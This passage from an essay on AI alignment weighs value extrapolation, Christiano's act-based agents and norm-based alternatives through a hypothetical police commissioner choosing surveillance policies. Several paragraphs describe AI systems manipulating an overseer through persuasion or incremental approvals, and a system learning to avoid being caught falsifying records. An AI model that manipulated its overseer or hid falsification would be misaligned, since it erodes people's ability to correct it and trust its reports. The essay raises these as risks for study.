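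There is also little evidence that order changes what people believe in the long run. In the 2012 study, philosophers considered the general principle that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. 62% endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order, and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the 2015 study the figures were almost the same, at 59% and 62%. The example of the commissioner, who settles permanently on opposite views, is therefore still hypothetical.

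### Judgment under unfamiliar conditions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, suggested in 2018 that human values may have the same weaknesses as machine-learning systems. These systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and someone who studies one can usually design inputs that fool it. People formed their moral reactions in a narrow range of situations, and powerful AI could soon give them choices far outside that range. Even an AI system designed to help people might corrupt their values by offering too many new options too quickly. Other systems might corrupt them deliberately, by searching for arguments that change people's minds.

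The commissioner's intuitions about privacy come from a time when officers could follow only a few suspects at once. Those intuitions may be a poor guide to a city that records everyone, and thinking longer won't help much if all her reasoning relies on them.

Deliberate persuasion may be worse because its success is easy to measure, as in Christiano's example of the voter Bob. If AI systems compete to persuade the commissioner, they will probably improve faster at changing her mind than at helping her decide well.

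Dai's argument is partly an analogy with image classifiers, and nobody has shown that careful people have weaknesses as extreme. People can also talk to each other, take time over a decision and distrust anyone who is too convincing, although these defences developed against human persuaders and may not work as well against AI.

### Whose reflection counts

Even if the commissioner's considered judgment were reliable, it would be only one person's judgment about a policy that affects many others. Policy F affects burglary victims, residents who attend protests and people the cameras might misidentify. The agendas define success by reference to an overseer but give little guidance on who should appoint her.

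Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate from everyone alive. He thought programmers deserved no more influence than anyone else, and argued that even people with opposed values could accept this. He imagined terrorists who were writing a superintelligence and were honestly afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them to allow for the possibility that their own morals were mistaken, and to extrapolate from all of humanity. They would give him the same advice, since they couldn't persuade him to include only people who agreed with them.

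That is a good reason for rivals to accept a shared procedure, but it doesn't settle how the procedure should combine their wishes. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, settled preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Suppose that in a group of 100 residents, 60 mildly favour Policy F, with a strength of 1 each, and 10 strongly oppose it. The opponents win by 80 to 60 if their preferences have a strength of 8 each, but lose by 60 to 50 if the strength is 5. Someone has to decide how to measure strength, and people with different interests will prefer different scales.

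Dai has also pointed out that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings, including how the people around them compete for status. Some people may want to protect their current views from further reflection. Extrapolating those views anyway would override what they want, but not doing so may preserve views they hold only because of their surroundings.

### Leaving the deep questions open

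Christiano's act-based agents could avoid most of this, because they aim only at what the person who assigned the task would want now, given a few hours to think. He has described the wider aim as keeping people safe, letting them deliberate however they like, preserving their options in the meantime, and then doing what they decide they want.

This works well for many decisions. Whichever argument the commissioner heard first, she would want to stay alive, know the true number of burglaries and be able to switch the cameras off. An AI system can act on those wishes without a theory of value or an answer to the Galaxy Joe case. If it misjudges what she wants on a smaller matter, she can correct it later.

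But short reflection does not remove the effects of order and wording. The philosophers in the experiments still showed them after reflecting for a minute or two. A near-term approach makes each mistake less harmful, provided the commissioner notices it while she can still reverse it. She might approve cameras on one street, then on the next, with a good reason each time. By the time she has approved every street, she may have come to see nothing wrong with Policy F, and then she won't want to correct it.

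The system therefore has to avoid manipulating her, so someone must define manipulation. The definition can't rule out all influence, because the system has to put some facts first whenever it describes Policy F. An influence might be legitimate if she would approve of it on reflection, but that again raises the question of which kind of reflection counts. Christiano's own sketch of a formal goal for such a system similarly relies on imagined people who deliberate for a very long time, review everything the system did, and rate its behaviour on a scale from −1 to 1.

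Some choices also can't wait. A decision to release a new gene into an ecosystem may be permanent. If the commissioner postpones Policy F for ten years while she thinks about privacy, roughly 50,000 burglaries will happen that the cameras would have prevented. Someone has to judge whether keeping options open is worth the harm caused by waiting.

So the near-term reply avoids the problem in cases where every reasonable version of the overseer would agree, and postpones it in other cases. Christiano seems to intend this. Arbital's account of act-based agents says that relying on actual people is not a very long-term solution, and is meant to last at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable and has moved past today's thinking about AI. Postponing the problem is a good idea if people will then be wiser and still free to choose. But if AI systems gradually change what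 people care about in the meantime, as Dai fears, people will be less able to answer the question well than they are now.

### Norms instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and others argued in 2024 that AI systems should not aim to satisfy anyone's preferences, even idealized ones. They doubt that preferences capture what people value, or that a single ranking can combine the values of people who disagree. They propose that an AI system instead follow norms suited to its role, such as assistant, and negotiated by everyone the role affects.

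People already handle disagreement this way. Two citizens can disagree about the purpose of prison and still agree that a judge must hear both sides and refuse bribes. The norms for a police adviser might require it to report evidence against its own recommendation, never falsify records, and tell the city council as well as the commissioner about any plan to collect residents' data. An adviser that followed these norms would reject Policy C without anyone having to work out what the commissioner would think of it after a week.

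Norms have gaps, however. The rule about residents' data requires the adviser to disclose Policy F, but doesn't settle whether to recommend it. Most existing norms are meant for human advisers, who can't test thousands of phrasings on a model of their client. Extending the norms to new situations takes judgment, and the people negotiating them can be as badly informed, as open to persuasion or as unequal in power as anyone else. Zhi-Xuan's proposal also doesn't solve the technical problem, because a system meant to learn "never falsify records" from examples may instead learn "never get caught falsifying records".

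Norms do offer a practical way to choose the order of arguments. A court fixes the order of speeches in advance, gives both sides a chance to reply and applies the same rule to every case. It doesn't try to discover which side a perfectly neutral juror would hear first. The city could require its AI system to follow the same kind of rule when presenting Policy F. The commissioner's verdict might still depend on which argument came first, but the system would not have chosen the order to produce a particular verdict.
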